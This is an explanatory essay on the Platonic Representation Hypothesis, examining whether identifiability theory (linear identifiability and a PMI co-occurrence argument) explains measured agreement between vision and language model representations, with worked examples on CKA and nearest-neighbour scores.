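# Identifiability and the Convergence of Vision and Language Model Representations

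## What has to be explained, and how identifiability might explain it

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that neural networks, as they grow larger and train on more data, come to represent the world in the same way, even when one network processes only images and another only text. A network's representation, or embedding, of an input is a vector (a list of numbers) that the network computes from the input and uses in its later steps. Several groups have measured partial agreement between the representations of image models and language models, but why they agree is an open question. One possible explanation comes from identifiability theory, the part of statistics that studies when observable data determine the hidden quantities inside a model. Its theorems prove that certain models must learn equivalent representations if their training succeeds perfectly.

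DINOv2 is an image encoder trained on photographs without captions to give similar vectors to different crops of the same photograph. OpenLLaMA-3B is a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in written text. Neither ever processed the other's kind of data. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) fed 1,024 Wikipedia images to DINOv2 and the matching captions to OpenLLaMA-3B. For every image they listed the ten other images with the closest vectors, and for every caption the ten closest captions. If the two arrangements were unrelated, an image's list and its caption's list would share about 1% of their items on average. They shared 13.5%. The overlap is far from complete, and Koepke and colleagues think it reflects only coarse categories, but neither model was trained to match the other.

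Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that such networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", despite different data, objectives and modalities (kinds of input). In their account, images (X) and text (Y) are both projections of the world (Z). A network trained on either one models the statistics of its data, and since both X and Y derive from Z, the two networks' vectors become aligned with Z and so with each other. "Reality" here means only the joint probability distribution over the events that generate the data. They proposed that scale drives this convergence, and found that more capable language models agree better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend flattens for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and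 What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using cleaner and more informative captions, though agreement across modalities stayed well below agreement within one.

### Comparing two sets of vectors

We write f(x) for the vector a network assigns to an input x. The individual numbers in f(x) mean little by themselves, because two networks can store the same arrangement of inputs in different coordinates. Here are three imaginary models with two-dimensional representations of the same three inputs.

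| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 1.8) |
| bus | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) |

Models A and B assign different vectors to every input, but B is just A rotated by 90 degrees, so the relations between inputs are the same. The inner product of cat and dog (the sum of the products of their coordinates) is 0.8 in both models, that of dog and bus is 0.6, and that of cat and bus is 0. The table of all these inner products, K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, is the model's kernel. A and B have the same kernel, so they are equivalent up to a rotation. Model C is A with the second coordinate tripled, which changes the kernel. C is equivalent to A only up to an invertible linear map. Such maps include stretching and shearing as well as rotation.

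Kernels also make it possible to compare DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA even though the two models never receive the same input. Huh and colleagues number the image–caption pairs. Entry (i, j) of the vision kernel is the inner product of DINOv2's vectors for images i and j, and entry (i, j) of the language kernel is the inner product of OpenLLaMA's vectors for captions i and j. Both kernels therefore have one row and one column per pair, regardless of the length of each model's vectors.

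Two scores for comparing such tables recur in this literature. The 13.5% figure is a mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. For each item, this score takes the k closest items in each model, counts how many are on both lists, and divides by k. The results are then averaged over all items. The score runs from 0 to 1, and chance level is about k/n for n items. It depends only on which items are on the lists, so it is unaffected by the order of the neighbours or by how more distant items are arranged.

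Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the whole table. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, built it on the idea of measuring the similarity of every pair of examples within each representation first, and comparing the two patterns of similarity afterwards. The calculation removes the averages from both kernels, treats each table as one very long vector, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

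CKA(K, L) = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖),

where the bars mark the centred tables. A score of 1 means that the centred tables are proportional. Because every pair counts, CKA penalises two models for disagreeing about how far apart two unrelated things are. Huh and colleagues moved to nearest neighbours for roughly this reason: CKA had shown them only a very weak trend, even within one modality, and they doubted that the precise similarity of an orange and Bill Gates mattered.

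Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one constant changes neither score, but stretching it more in some directions than in others can change both. The nearest neighbour of dog is cat in model A and bus in model C, measured by the angle between vectors, as is usual for the nearest-neighbour score. With k = 1, the mutual nearest-neighbour score between A and C is therefore two thirds, and their CKA is about 0.97. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) contrasts CKA on this point with canonical correlation analysis, an older family of scores that stays constant under any invertible linear map.

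### What training can settle

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task on the training data. The population optimum is the function that would minimise this loss given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. For a language model, this function assigns each possible next token a probability equal to the frequency with which that token follows the context in the source of the text.

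Identifiability concerns how far a model's outputs at the optimum determine its internal representations. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position: An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, explain it with the colour of an object in a picture, which can be described by its red, green and blue components or by hue, saturation and value. Both descriptions yield the same picture, so pictures alone cannot distinguish them. In identifiability theory, such indistinguishable descriptions form an equivalence class, and the question is how large that class is. A representation is identifiable up to a given class of transformations if any two models with the same output distribution have representations that differ only by one of those transformations.

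Models A and C show why the class usually cannot be as small as one would like. Suppose that both are standard language models, which score each possible next token y by the inner product of f(x) with a second vector g(y), the token's unembedding, and convert the scores into probabilities. Let C's unembeddings be A's with the second coordinate divided by three. This cancels the tripling of the second coordinate in C's representation, so A and C give every token the same score and make identical predictions on every input. No amount of training data could distinguish them, even though a dog is closer to a cat in one and closer to a bus in the other. For models of this form, predictions can determine the representation at most up to an invertible linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that predictions do determine it up to such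 a map for a large family of models, a property called linear identifiability.

### The shared-optimum argument

With these terms in place, the explanation that identifiability seems to offer for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA has four premises.

1. The two models' training objectives have the same population optimum, once both are written as functions of the state of the world and not of pixels or words.
2. Both trained models reach that optimum.
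3. The optimum fixes the representation up to a simple map, such as a rotation or an invertible linear map.
4. The similarity score does not change under that map.

It follows that the score between the two models is 1, which means perfect agreement. But the best score between a language model and a vision model that Huh and colleagues reported was 0.16, so at least one premise is false of real models. A defender of the argument has to claim that the premises hold approximately and that approximate premises give approximate agreement, which needs its own proof.

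Huh and colleagues came close to the first two premises when they suggested that larger models are better at finding a common optimum, provided the objectives "share similar minimizers". The most explicit version for several modalities is a theorem by Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by matching the representations of two inputs that its designers treat as views of each other (a positive pair). A second term in the loss stops all the vectors from collapsing into one. Suppose that every state of the world gives its own distinct image and its own distinct caption, and that the image model's positive pairs link the same world states, with the same probabilities, as the text model's. Then going from images to captions only relabels the states, so the two losses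 are the same function of the states' representations and have the same minimisers. If those minimisers are unique up to rotation, which Balestriero and LeCun prove for one class of JEPA under a condition on the positive pairs, two perfectly trained encoders differ by a single rotation.

The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes a lot. Premise 1 is that the models share the same positive pairs, and premise 2 is that they are trained perfectly. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

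When data and objectives differ, Premise 1 is the doubtful one. DINOv2's positive pairs are crops of one photograph, so its loss rewards encoding whatever two crops have in common, including lighting and viewpoint, which few captions mention. OpenLLaMA's loss rewards encoding whatever helps predict the next token, including an author's style, which can't be seen in a photograph. Nothing guarantees that the two losses share an optimum, and on the face of it they don't. Linear identifiability doesn't help, because it assumes two models that assign the same probabilities to the same outputs given the same inputs, and an image encoder that never predicts a token has no such probabilities to compare. Reizinger and colleagues see the problem even among image models, suggesting that different ways of cropping and distorting the training images may have different "Platonic ideals".

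The other premises have problems even when the data and objectives are the same. Real training stops short of the optimum, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can both come arbitrarily close to it and still have representations that no linear map relates. Premises 3 and 4 also do not match, because next-token prediction determines a representation at best up to an invertible linear map, whereas CKA and the nearest-neighbour score are unchanged only under rotation and uniform scaling. Two language models could therefore satisfy the first three premises and still score below 1, as A and C do. A smaller problem is that rotations exist only between spaces of equal dimension. When Balestriero and LeCun compared DINOv2's 768-number vectors with their text model's 384-number vectors, they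 had to fit a more general map that their theorem does not cover.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who cite the hypothesis may mean any of three things. The first is that models agree, in the sense that their kernels are more similar than chance would produce, which can be tested by measurement. The second is that models agree because they share an optimum, which is a causal claim about training. The third is that they share a model of reality.

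Models can agree without sharing an optimum. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, against 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained models have not reached an optimum, so something else must make them similar, and the paper attributes the similarity to their shared transformer architecture. This result is about pairs of language models and does not carry over directly to images and text. When Balestriero and LeCun compared an image encoder with text encoders, the nearest-neighbour score was at chance before training and rose during training. Learning therefore probably does produce the agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. That is still weaker than the second claim, because two models can learn similar things without being near the same optimum, or any optimum.

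A shared optimum need not be a model of reality. Two language models trained without limit on the same archive of horoscopes would share an optimum, and identifiability would make their representations equivalent, whether or not astrology is true. Reizinger and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute identifiability. Relative identifiability means that two trained models are equivalent to each other. Absolute identifiability means that a trained model is equivalent to the true hidden factors behind the data, and proving it requires assumptions about how the world generates those data. The linear identifiability that Roeder and colleagues proved is relative.

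Huh and colleagues made much the same distinction when they separated their hypothesis from what Bansal and colleagues had named the "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, in which all well-performing networks represent the world alike. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis adds that the common representation reflects the statistics of the underlying reality. How much this adds depends on how one reads Z. In their mathematical account, an event can be a state of the world at some moment, but they also allow it to be "any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning". On that second reading, a model of reality is a model of which observations tend to occur together, so the third claim is much weaker than its name suggests.

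## The theorem for two models trained on the same prediction task

Premise 3 of the shared-optimum argument, that an optimum fixes the representation up to a simple map, is a theorem for a large family of models that includes GPT-style language models. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved it in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (preprint 2020; International Conference on Machine Learning 2021). They were interested in reproducibility, meaning whether a network retrained on the same data ends up with the same representation, and made no claim about images and text agreeing. The proof takes five lines of algebra. Each line relies on something the two models share, so the proof also shows where the argument stops working for models that share less.

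### Models that score outputs by inner products

Every model in the family scores an output y by the inner product of the embedding f(x) and the unembedding g(y), as models A and C did with tokens. Both vectors contain M numbers, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σᵤ exp(f(x)·g(u)),

where u runs over all candidate outputs. The exponential makes every term positive, and the sum in the denominator, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

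The candidates depend on the task. A language model chooses among the tokens in its vocabulary, and an image classifier chooses among its class labels. The family also includes some kinds of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs dissimilar ones. In one version of Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC), for example, the network receives a patch from the top half of a photograph and learns to pick out the patch from the bottom half of the same photograph. The candidates are that patch and a set of distractors from other photographs.

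The theorem compares two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), with the same M. If they assign the same probability to every output given every input, and their unembeddings are varied enough (the diversity condition), then there is an invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every input x.

The diversity condition requires that there be M pairs of outputs (a, b) whose difference vectors g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent. No difference is then a weighted sum of the others, and together they span all M dimensions. In the original version of the theorem, the same pairs must also give linearly independent differences in the other model.

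### The proof

Take any input x and any two outputs a and b. Since the models assign the same probabilities, the ratio of a's probability to b's is the same in both:

(1) p(a | x) / p(b | x) = p′(a | x) / p′(b | x).

Now replace each probability with the softmax formula. Within one model, the probabilities of a and b have the same normaliser, so it cancels:

(2) exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b)) = exp(f′(x)·g′(a)) / exp(f′(x)·g′(b)).

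The normaliser was the only complicated part of the formula. Taking logarithms of what remains gives

(3) (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

If we know the first model and the unembeddings of the second, this is a linear equation in the M unknown coordinates of f′(x). One equation cannot settle M unknowns, so we need M of them, one for each pair in the diversity condition. Write the M differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a square matrix L, and the corresponding differences in the second model as the columns of L′. The M equations then become

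(4) Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x),

where ᵀ stands for the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The diversity condition guarantees that L′ has an inverse, and multiplying by the inverse of its transpose gives

(5) f′(x) = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ f(x).

So A = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ. It is invertible because L is invertible as well. It is also the same for every input, because L and L′ contain only unembeddings and x appears in neither. (The preprint has the transpose in its last equation but drops it in the sentence that follows.)

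Roeder and his co-authors also state that the two models' unembeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. This is slightly too strong, because adding one fixed vector to every unembedding shifts all the scores for a given input by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities therefore determine only the differences between unembeddings. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for these differences, which transform by the inverse transpose of A, cancelling the effect of A on the scores.

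### An example with three tokens

Let M be 2, and let the vocabulary have three tokens. Both models receive the text "She drank a glass of", which Model 1 represents as (1, 2).

| Next token | Unembedding in Model 1 | Unembedding in Model 2 | Score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sand | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |
| tea | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.24 |
| milk | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.67 |

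The scores in the table are Model 1's. If Model 2 assigns the same probabilities, it must have the same scores, since "sand" scores 0 in both models for every input. If Model 2's representation is (s, t), its score for "tea" is 2s, which must be 1, and its score for "milk" is s + t, which must be 2. The only solution is (0.5, 1.5).

The matrix gives the same answer. With "sand" as b in both pairs, L is the identity matrix and L′ has the columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). A then has the rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1), and it sends (1, 2) to (0.5, 1.5). Without the transpose, A would have the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). The result would be (−0.5, 2), and Model 2 would give "tea" a score of −1.

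The same A applies to every other text. Suppose Model 1 represents "In the morning he brewed some" as (2, −1), which makes "tea" the most likely next token. Model 2 must then represent it as (1, −2). The inner product of the two texts' representations is 0 in Model 1 and −2.5 in Model 2, so the two models have different kernels, as models A and C did.

### How varied the unembeddings have to be

M independent differences require at least M + 1 outputs, so three tokens are just enough for two dimensions but too few for three. If both models in the example had a third coordinate that was 0 in every unembedding, this coordinate of f(x) would have no effect on any score. Model 1 could store the length of the text in it and Model 2 could fill it with noise. Their predictions would still be identical, but no matrix would turn one representation into the other.

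Language models have more outputs than the theorem requires. Nielsen and colleagues noted in their 2025 paper that GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, while its representations have on the order of a thousand numbers. Image classifiers often have too few outputs. With ten classes there are at most nine independent differences, so the theorem applies only if the last representation has nine numbers or fewer. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 version that this may be restrictive, and they call it "an interesting curiosity" that their result covers supervised classifiers.

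The differences can be dependent even when there are enough outputs. Roeder and colleagues argue that exact dependence has probability zero when a network starts from random weights. Near dependence is harder to rule out, and it weakens the conclusion. Suppose the unembeddings of "tea" and "milk" were (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). Moving the second coordinate of f(x) by one unit would then change the ratio between the two probabilities by only about 1%, so two models could make almost the same predictions despite differing greatly in that coordinate. Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing other pairs of outputs in such cases, which helps only if the vocabulary contains better ones. Near dependence is one reason the theorem is fragile for models that are only near the optimum.

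Later versions of the theorem need weaker assumptions. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) require only one of the two models to be diverse, but its embeddings and its unembedding differences must both span the whole space. If L is invertible, equation (4) gives f(x) = (L′L⁻¹)ᵀ f′(x), and since the vectors f(x) span all M dimensions, the matrix must be invertible. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. A linear map then relates only the parts of the representations that affect the scores, and the other parts, like the third coordinate above, can differ in any way.

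### What the two models have to share

Equation (1) contains most of the theorem's assumptions. Both sides have the same input x and the same outputs a and b, so the two models must receive the same inputs and assign probabilities to the same outputs. The two sides must also be exactly equal for every input and for enough pairs of outputs. Equation (4) also requires equal dimensions, because otherwise L and L′ could not both be square.

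The theorem also concerns only the last representation in the network, the vector f(x) that enters the softmax. The proof does not constrain the earlier layers, so two networks could arrive at the same f(x) by quite different intermediate steps and need not have the same architecture or number of layers.

Now let the second model be an image model. To make the assumptions as favorable to the theorem as possible, suppose that it was trained with CPC, so that it belongs to the family, and let x be an image together with its caption, so that both models can be treated as having the same input. The left side of equation (1) is the language model's ratio between two tokens, say "milk" and "tea". The right side should be the image model's ratio between the same two tokens, but the image model assigns probabilities to patches of photographs, not to "milk" or "tea", so the proof stops at its first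 line. The theorem would still apply to two perfectly trained CPC models with the same patches, and to two perfectly trained language models with the same text, but it gives no equation that connects an image model with a language model.

The theorem can cover models with different inputs, such as pixels and words, but it requires them to share outputs. Suppose an image classifier and a caption classifier choose among the same 1,000 categories, have final representations of 500 numbers each, and assign the same probabilities whenever an image and a caption belong together. If x stands for the pair, all five lines of the proof still hold, given diversity, and the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map. This would be a theorem about agreement between vision and language, but it would not apply to DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, which have no outputs in common.

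### What follows for language models

GPT-style models fit the form directly. The input x is the text so far, f(x) is the network's final vector at the last position, and g(y) is the vector stored for token y in a lookup table. If a model adds a fixed bias to each token's score, we can include it in the dot product by appending a 1 to f(x) and the token's bias to g(y).

BERT, a language model from 2018, is trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the rest of the passage. Here x is the passage with those tokens hidden, f(x) is the network's final vector at the position of a hidden token, and g(y) again comes from a table. Roeder and colleagues say that Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as vectors, is not in the family because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

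Two GPT-style models with the same vocabulary and the same M, trained on text from the same source, have the same distribution if both reach the population optimum. If the diversity condition also holds, the theorem implies that their final representations are linearly equivalent.

Marconato and colleagues spell out this step and point out its weakness, which is that the models must be able to represent the true distribution. A softmax gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, but many sequences never occur in real text, so a model of this form can approach the true distribution without ever equaling it. A fixed M restricts the available distributions further. If the models cannot represent the true distribution, the proof does not show that two of them will learn the same approximation to it.

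Where the theorem does apply, any property that can be computed from one model's representations with a linear formula can also be computed from the other's with a linear formula. Suppose that the inner product of some vector w with f(x) indicates whether a passage is in English. Then the inner product of (A⁻¹)ᵀw with f′(x) is the same number. Marconato and colleagues extend this result to several regularities found in language models, such as the vector from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". If the diversity condition holds, such a regularity is present either in all models with the same distribution or in none of them.

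The theorem does not relate a GPT to a BERT, even if they have the same vocabulary. A GPT predicts a token from the text before it and a BERT from the text on both sides, so perfect training would give them different conditional distributions. The theorem also does not relate two GPT-style models with different vocabularies, so it does not apply to many comparisons between models from different developers. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of the result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but have not proved it.

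### The original experiments

Independently trained models almost never have exactly the same distribution, so the theorem strictly applies to hardly any real pairs. Roeder and colleagues therefore tested whether models from the family come close to linear equivalence. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of one set of vectors that correlate most strongly with linear combinations of the other. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two sets and 0 if they are uncorrelated. For large representations, they first kept only the directions in which each representation varies most (its top principal components), because noise in the remaining directions can produce high correlations by chance.

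The first experiment was a simulation in which every assumption held by design. The inputs were random points in a plane, divided into 18 classes by their angle from the origin, and the representations had two dimensions. One network was trained on these classes, and its predictions then served as the true labels, which ensured that a network could represent the true distribution. Two more networks of the same architecture, starting from different random weights, learned those labels. The mean correlation between their representations rose to its maximum within about 4,000 training steps.

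The image experiments used pairs of networks trained with CPC on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The task was to match top and bottom patches, and each representation had 64 numbers. The correlation within a pair rose during training. It was also higher when the networks had more training images and when they were wider, across widths from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. The comparisons of data size and width each used five pairs of networks per setting.

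All of these trends fit the theorem if more data, capacity and training bring both networks closer to a shared optimum. They would also appear if larger networks tended to learn in similar ways. Because the usual training loss gives only weak guarantees of linear similarity, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) suspect that such a tendency contributes, perhaps early in training.

Roeder and colleagues ran two experiments on text. In the smaller one, two word-embedding models learned two-dimensional representations from the Billion Word dataset, and a single fitted linear map made one model's word vectors lie almost on top of the other's. In the larger one, they passed about 2,000 sentences through each of the four published sizes of GPT-2, took the representations at the last layer and at three earlier layers, and compared every pair of models using 16, 64, 256 and 768 principal components. Correlations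 were higher at the last layer, the only one the theorem covers, than at the earlier layers. In the 2021 version, they report that the last layer's mean correlation approaches 1.0 and call this "strong evidence of linear identifiability".

That number is striking, but the four models differ in width, so they do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. The more important limit is that all four versions of GPT-2 come from one developer and have the same basic design, training data and vocabulary. In the other experiments, the two networks in each pair also had the same architecture and training dataset. The results are evidence that retraining or resizing a model leaves its last representation nearly the same up to a linear map, but none of the experiments compared models trained on different datasets or different tasks.

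More recent evidence on language models is limited. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with closer next-token scores agree more on how strongly each input token influences the prediction. This finding is similar to the theorem, but it concerns sensitivity to the input and does not address f(x).

An informal forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, compared models of one to three billion parameters using a version of CKA corrected for bias. Two Llama models scored up to 0.9, and 0.6 on average over their layers. Pairs from different families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia) scored at most about 0.2, and their similarity fell sharply in the last few layers, where Roeder and colleagues had found the highest correlations. The two findings are compatible because CKA can be low between representations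 that are exactly linearly equivalent, and because models with different vocabularies do not satisfy equation (1). The post suggests that the last layers may specialise in each model's own way of predicting tokens.

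## The co-occurrence argument for convergence across modalities

Linear identifiability requires two models that score the same outputs, and DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA have no outputs in common. Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence avoids this requirement. Each of their models scores pairs of its own inputs, images with images or texts with texts. The two models share only how often the events behind those inputs occur together. The conclusion is stronger than linear identifiability because it determines the kernel itself, but it depends on assumptions about the world as well as about the models.

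### From co-occurrence to a kernel

The argument treats the world as a sequence of discrete events that follow an unknown probability distribution. A network receives only observations of these events, such as images or words. Huh and colleagues assume that observations are deterministic and bijective, meaning that an event always produces the same image, and no two events produce the same image. The same holds for text.

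Two observations co-occur if their events lie within a fixed number of steps of each other, called the window. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a co-occurring pair consists of a and b, with both orders counted alike, and let P(a) be the overall probability of a. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair is

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If a and b co-occur exactly as often as they would by chance, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if they co-occur more often than that and negative if they co-occur less often.

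The learner is contrastive. It receives either a positive pair (two co-occurring observations) or a negative pair (two observations drawn independently), and has to classify it. Its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive is the inner product ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩. If a fraction q of the training pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives the correct log odds:

ln [q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b))] = PMI(a, b) + ln [q / (1 − q)].

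The population loss is lowest when the kernel, which is the inner product of a pair's representations, equals the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus the same constant for every pair.

A more common loss, InfoNCE, makes the learner pick the positive partner of a from a set that also contains several negatives. Adding the same number to all of a's scores doesn't affect the choice, so this loss determines the scores only up to an offset c(a) that could vary with a. But inner products and PMI are both symmetric in a and b, so c(a) must equal c(b), and the offset is again a constant.

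The link between embeddings and PMI is older than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) traces the InfoNCE result to van den Oord and colleagues in 2018, and a similar result for word embeddings to Levy and Goldberg in 2014. Huh and colleagues extended the link from one modality to several.

### Why images and text would share an optimum

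A bijective observation function maps each event to a distinct observation, so it preserves probabilities. If the words "red" and "orange" each correspond to exactly one event, they occur and co-occur exactly as often as those events do. P(a, b) and the PMI are therefore the same whether a and b stand for events, images or words. In the example on Huh and colleagues' project page, the kernel entry for the words "red" and "orange" and the entry for two patches of those colours both equal the PMI of the underlying events plus a constant.

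Different data can give the same optimum because going from images to text only relabels the events, as in the JEPA theorem by Balestriero and LeCun. The two losses therefore have the same minimisers if the networks are flexible enough to assign any vector to any image or word.

The optimum also leaves less freedom in the representation than next-token prediction does. In next-token prediction, the unembeddings can cancel a stretch of the representation, but here the same f appears on both sides. Replacing f with Af changes the score to f(a)ᵀAᵀA f(b), which equals the original score for all pairs only if AᵀA acts as the identity on the space that the representations span. A must therefore be a rotation or reflection of that space. In general, two sets of vectors with the same pairwise inner products differ only by such a map.

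The first loss fixes the constant through q, but InfoNCE leaves it free, so an image model and a text model can end up with different constants. Any constant cancels from the squared distance between two vectors, K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b), so the two arrangements have the same shape and differ at most by a rotation and a shift. CKA removes the shift when it centres the kernels. The nearest-neighbour score uses angles measured from the origin, so it can fall below 1 even when both models are optimal.

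Even if every assumption held, the models would share only pairwise statistics of the world. The kernel would be the same whether thunder followed lightning or preceded it, because co-occurrence ignores order. *Reality and Practice* accepts the formalism but objects to the name "Platonic", arguing that the derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic of the data and that nothing in the mathematics requires a Platonic reality behind it. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also reject the Platonic conclusion and point out that all the data come from human conditions on Earth. Huh and colleagues themselves present the PMI kernel as only one candidate for the shared representation.

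### A world with three events

An invented world has three events, A, B and C, and 30 co-occurrences, counted in both orders. Each event accounts for 10 of the 30, so if events co-occurred by chance, every cell of the 3 × 3 table would have an expected count of 3.33.

| Pair | Count in each cell | Ratio to chance | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA, BB | 6 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| CC | 8 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
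| AB, BA | 3 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| AC, CA, BC, CB | 1 | 0.3 | −1.20 |

The PMI of A and B is ln 0.9, and the PMI of either with C is ln 0.3. As it stands, this table can't be a kernel. The nine entries of a kernel sum to the squared length of f(A) + f(B) + f(C), which cannot be negative, but these entries sum to −2.98. Adding a constant c to every entry raises the sum by 9c, so c must be at least 0.33. The squared length of any weighted sum of the three vectors must also be non-negative, which raises the minimum to about 0.35.

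With that constant, the three vectors fit in a plane:

f(A) = (0.77, 0.59), f(B) = (0.77, −0.59), f(C) = (−1.11, 0).

The first coordinate separates C from the other two events, and the second separates A from B. An image model and a text model that both reach the optimum with this constant must represent the events as this triangle, up to rotation.

The classification loss can reach this optimum only if its constant, ln [q / (1 − q)], is at least 0.35. This requires q, the share of training pairs that are positive, to be at least 59%. If half the pairs are positive, the constant is 0 and no set of vectors attains the correct log odds.

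### Whether vectors can reproduce the table

For some PMI tables, no constant is enough. Suppose A and B each co-occurred with themselves 3 times and with each other 6 times in each order. The squared distance between f(A) and f(B) would then be 2 ln 0.9 − 2 ln 1.8, or about −1.39, whatever the constant. The same problem arises with a one-step window when two events strictly alternate, like the tick and tock of a clock.

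Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough, a condition they call "somewhat strict". The condition is stricter than this suggests, because it requires that no two different events co-occur more often than chance and that the PMI values of all pairs of different events lie in a band whose width is roughly inversely proportional to the number of events. With 1,000 equally likely events and a lowest ratio of 0.3, the band is about 0.008 wide. In such a world, all pairs of different events are almost equally similar, so two models have hardly any structure to agree on.

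The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three-event world fails it, because A, B and C would each have to co-occur with themselves at 8.1 times the chance rate to meet it, but exact vectors still exist for that world. Huh and colleagues also note that convergence doesn't need exact representation. That seems right, because two learners with the same target and the same limits could settle on the same approximation, but Huh and colleagues don't prove that this happens.

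The embedding dimension is a further limit. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) points out that a table of d-dimensional inner products plus a constant has rank at most d + 1. A PMI table for N inputs can have rank N, so reproducing it exactly could take nearly as many dimensions as there are distinct inputs, far more than DINOv2's 768. How much this matters depends on how quickly the strengths of successive directions in the PMI table (its spectrum) fall off. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) bounds the approximation error in terms of this decay and the dimension. If a few hundred directions account for most of the table, 768 dimensions may be enough for a close approximation.

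### When text has one word for two events

The argument assumes a bijection between events and observations so that PMI over events carries over to images and text. This assumption is clearly false for captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green. They also concede that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

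The three-event world illustrates this case. Suppose images still distinguish all three events, but text uses one word, W, for both A and B. W co-occurs with itself 6 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 18 times and with C twice in each order. W accounts for 20 of the 30 observations, so its ratio with C is (2/30) / (2/3 × 1/3) = 0.3, and its PMI with C is ln 0.3, the same as for A and B separately. Text no longer distinguishes A from B, because both have the same vector. The PMI of W with itself is ln 1.35, where 1.35 is the average of the old ratios 1.8 and 0.9.

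The contrast is preserved exactly only because A and B have the same ratio with C. In general, the ratio for a merged word is a weighted average of the ratios for the events it covers. If A's ratio with C were 0.5 and B's were 0.1, the merged ratio would again be 0.3, which is wrong for both. A representation learned from text would then misplace C as well as lose the distinction between A and B.

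Bijection also fails when one event has many descriptions. This is harmless if writers choose the description at random, such as "dog" or "hound", independently for each member of a pair. Both words then have the same co-occurrence ratios with every word, including each other, so the optimal learner gives them the same vector. But real writers tend to stick to one word. "Hound" then co-occurs with "hound" more than with "dog", and the learner gives the two words different vectors even though they describe the same event. As a result, the text kernel contains a stylistic distinction that the image kernel lacks.

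Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for bijective observations, that it fails for lossy or random ones, and that two models with access to fundamentally different information cannot converge to the same representation.

### The proposed cap on agreement

For inputs that carry different information, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker claim, that two representations would align only up to a limit set by the models' capacity and the mutual information between their inputs. Mutual information is the average number of bits one input reveals about the other. Huh and colleagues offer this claim as a starting point and leave open whether the limit matters in practice. Koepke and colleagues think it does, because richer captions improved agreement only up to a point.

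Part of the idea is already a theorem: two representations cannot share more information than their inputs do, because processing one input can't add information about the other. But CKA and the nearest-neighbour score compare geometries rather than measure shared information, and representations that share the same amount of information can have very different geometries.

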